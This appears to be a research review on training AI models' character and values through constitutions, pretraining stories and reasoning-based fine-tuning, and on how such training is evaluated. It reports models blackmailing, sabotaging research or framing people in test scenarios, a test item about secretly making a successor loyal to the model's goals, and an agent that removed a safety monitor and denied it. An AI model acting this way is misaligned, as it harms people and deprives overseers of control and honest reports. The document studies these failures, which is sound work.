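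In one test, the original model answered a question from a dataset not used in training, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The original model's ordinary answer could push the trained model to drop its character. A separate classifier tried to identify the character from the trained model's answer. The table gives the classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

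| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

In another test, users told the models to stop role-playing. Models given a character by a system prompt often dropped it, and the fully trained models were the best on average at keeping theirs.

These are good results for consistency, but a classifier can recognise a sarcastic or loving character from its wording alone. Maiya and colleagues say that the training changes manner more than content. In their main illustration, every version of a model declines to help a user buy steroids, and only the style differs. In the medical example, this kind of test could confirm that a model had learned a caring tone, but not whether it would tell someone to call an ambulance.

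To measure preferences, the team also told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and another AI model identified the choice from the answer. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. The models' preference for traits opposed to the constitution also weakened, although the constitutions described only the traits the team wanted. But the model that judged these answers had also written the example answers for distillation, so it may have favoured its own idea of each character. The paper acknowledges that using models as judges may make the results partly circular.

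The results for factual accuracy were less encouraging. Training Qwen to adopt the "flourishing" character, which is supposed to be candid and tell hard truths, lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 55% to 48%. Llama's score fell by 3 points and Gemma's barely changed. Qwen may have become more likely to state misconceptions it already had, but the result still suggests that a model can learn to sound frank without becoming more accurate.

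### Pretraining on stories about AI

Fine-tuning can select only from what pretraining has already made plausible to a model, so some researchers have tried changing the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the good action in one model's documents and the bad action in the other's.

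The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. For example, the model might be designing its successor and have the chance to make the successor secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The team based the invented documents on 2,671 of these questions and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any training as an assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
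|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-back questions matter most, because the model had not read thousands of stories about the same situation. On these questions, the good examples helped just as much, but the stories about badly behaved AI no longer did harm. All the models then received the same assistant training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. After this training, on the questions with matching documents, the model with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

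Adding the extra documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could add them to a nearly finished model. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

These comparisons are well controlled, but the test is close to the training in other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions, including the held-back ones, from texts about AI safety, and every question offers one clearly principled option and one that serves the AI's own interests. A model could score well by learning that an AI in a story about AI safety gives up power. That expectation is useful but narrower than good judgment, and the model doesn't have to think of the good action itself because it is one of the two options. The documents also included reasons for rejecting the alternative, so we can't tell from the experiment how much those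 reasons contributed.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tested the effect of reasons more directly. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the constitution as teaching the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) then reported how different training data affected behaviour in three fictional work situations where an AI agent with a strong goal can advance it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

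The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. They then added an instruction about ethics when generating new answers to such dilemmas, and removed it before training. The assistant still avoided the unethical option but more often discussed its values in its answers.

| Further training | Amount of text | Unethical actions |
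|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so they resemble the test much less than the other datasets do. Yet training on them matched the best result with about 1/28 of the text. The model trained on them also misbehaved least on a broader automated test.

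The 15% figure shows how little a model can learn from a correct action. Refusing to blackmail someone fits "behave ethically", but it also fits "stay on the assigned task" or "ignore suspicious emails". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on these dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 had learned to recognise a type of scenario.

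It is less clear that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. The ethical instruction may have also made the answers longer, clearer or better in other ways. Claude also revised the advice to fit the relevant parts of the constitution. Without that revision, the rate of unethical actions rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. So advice about dilemmas is not enough by itself, but the revision could have improved the reasoning, the recommendation or both. A cleaner experiment would compare good reasons with irrelevant ones while keeping the action and answer length the same.

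Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from questions and answers containing the same information. The researchers suggest that a model trained on a conversation in which Claude describes its values could learn either that the description is true or that the assistant makes things up when users ask about it.

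A model could also memorise the constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that recalled more of its contents also tended to resort to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the training had not led the model to fully apply the description of Claude to its own answers.

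### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI took a similar approach on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover.

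According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI was exploring new ways to teach its models the five values and the Spec's principles of behaviour. The announcement gave no results, but OpenAI promised to share them in future updates. The company also said that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations all support, so they do not teach what to do in hard cases. The drug questions have this problem. If OpenAI trains models on examples like these, the models will learn little about which value should take priority when two conflict.

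OpenAI has published results for a related method, though it is unclear whether this is one of the methods it had in mind in October. Its study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios, and reported broad improvements on alignment tests. This method teaches values through rewards, which need not include reasons for those values.

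OpenAI did not release the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, for 100 steps. It improved in subject areas left out of the training and on separate alignment tests, and it resisted prompts that asked it to adopt a bad character. Two newer models from other developers improved much less, so the size of the benefit in one model does not reliably predict its size in another. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough for the newer models, or that those models had less room to improve.

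### Tests by the people who chose the training data

In most of these experiments, the same team decided what counted as good behaviour, produced the examples and designed or chose the test. This is hard to avoid, but it makes it difficult to rule out that a shared style affected the results. If one AI model writes both the training examples and the test questions, a model trained on those examples can learn how that writer phrases a principled answer. Having a different team write the test, in another format and without access to the training data, would help. So would scoring actions instead of wording, as Anthropic's agent scenarios do.

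A test also becomes less informative once developers train models to do well on it. When Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to those in its own test, the measured rate of misconduct fell, but results on a separate automated audit did not improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's use of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and says that each has weaknesses. Fixed tests, for example, may not resemble real use, and the model may be able to tell that it is being tested.

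### From conversations to long tasks

Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is the main reason the model sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as an agent. They think the blackmail scenario was so unlike the safety training that the model treated it as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI in such stories. The model also behaved worse in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

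The team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing safety conversations. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Even so, the model improved somewhat faster on the agent scenarios than it did when trained on the original conversations. This is some of the best evidence that varied training data helps, because the new examples contained no new values and only applied the old ones in another setting.

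Long tasks remain largely untested. Joshi and colleagues scored single answers, Tice and colleagues used questions with two options, and the "Tell me more" test lasted two turns. Anthropic's agent scenarios are more realistic, but each centers on one obvious temptation. Over days of real work, a model may face many small choices that don't look like ethical dilemmas, while the instructions that describe its values become a tiny part of what it has read.

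In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). One incident cannot show whether training failed to teach the agent honesty or taught it to be honest only in conversations. To find out, a developer could choose a value that a model reliably shows in chat and measure how often the model still acts on it after ten, a hundred and a thousand steps of the same task.
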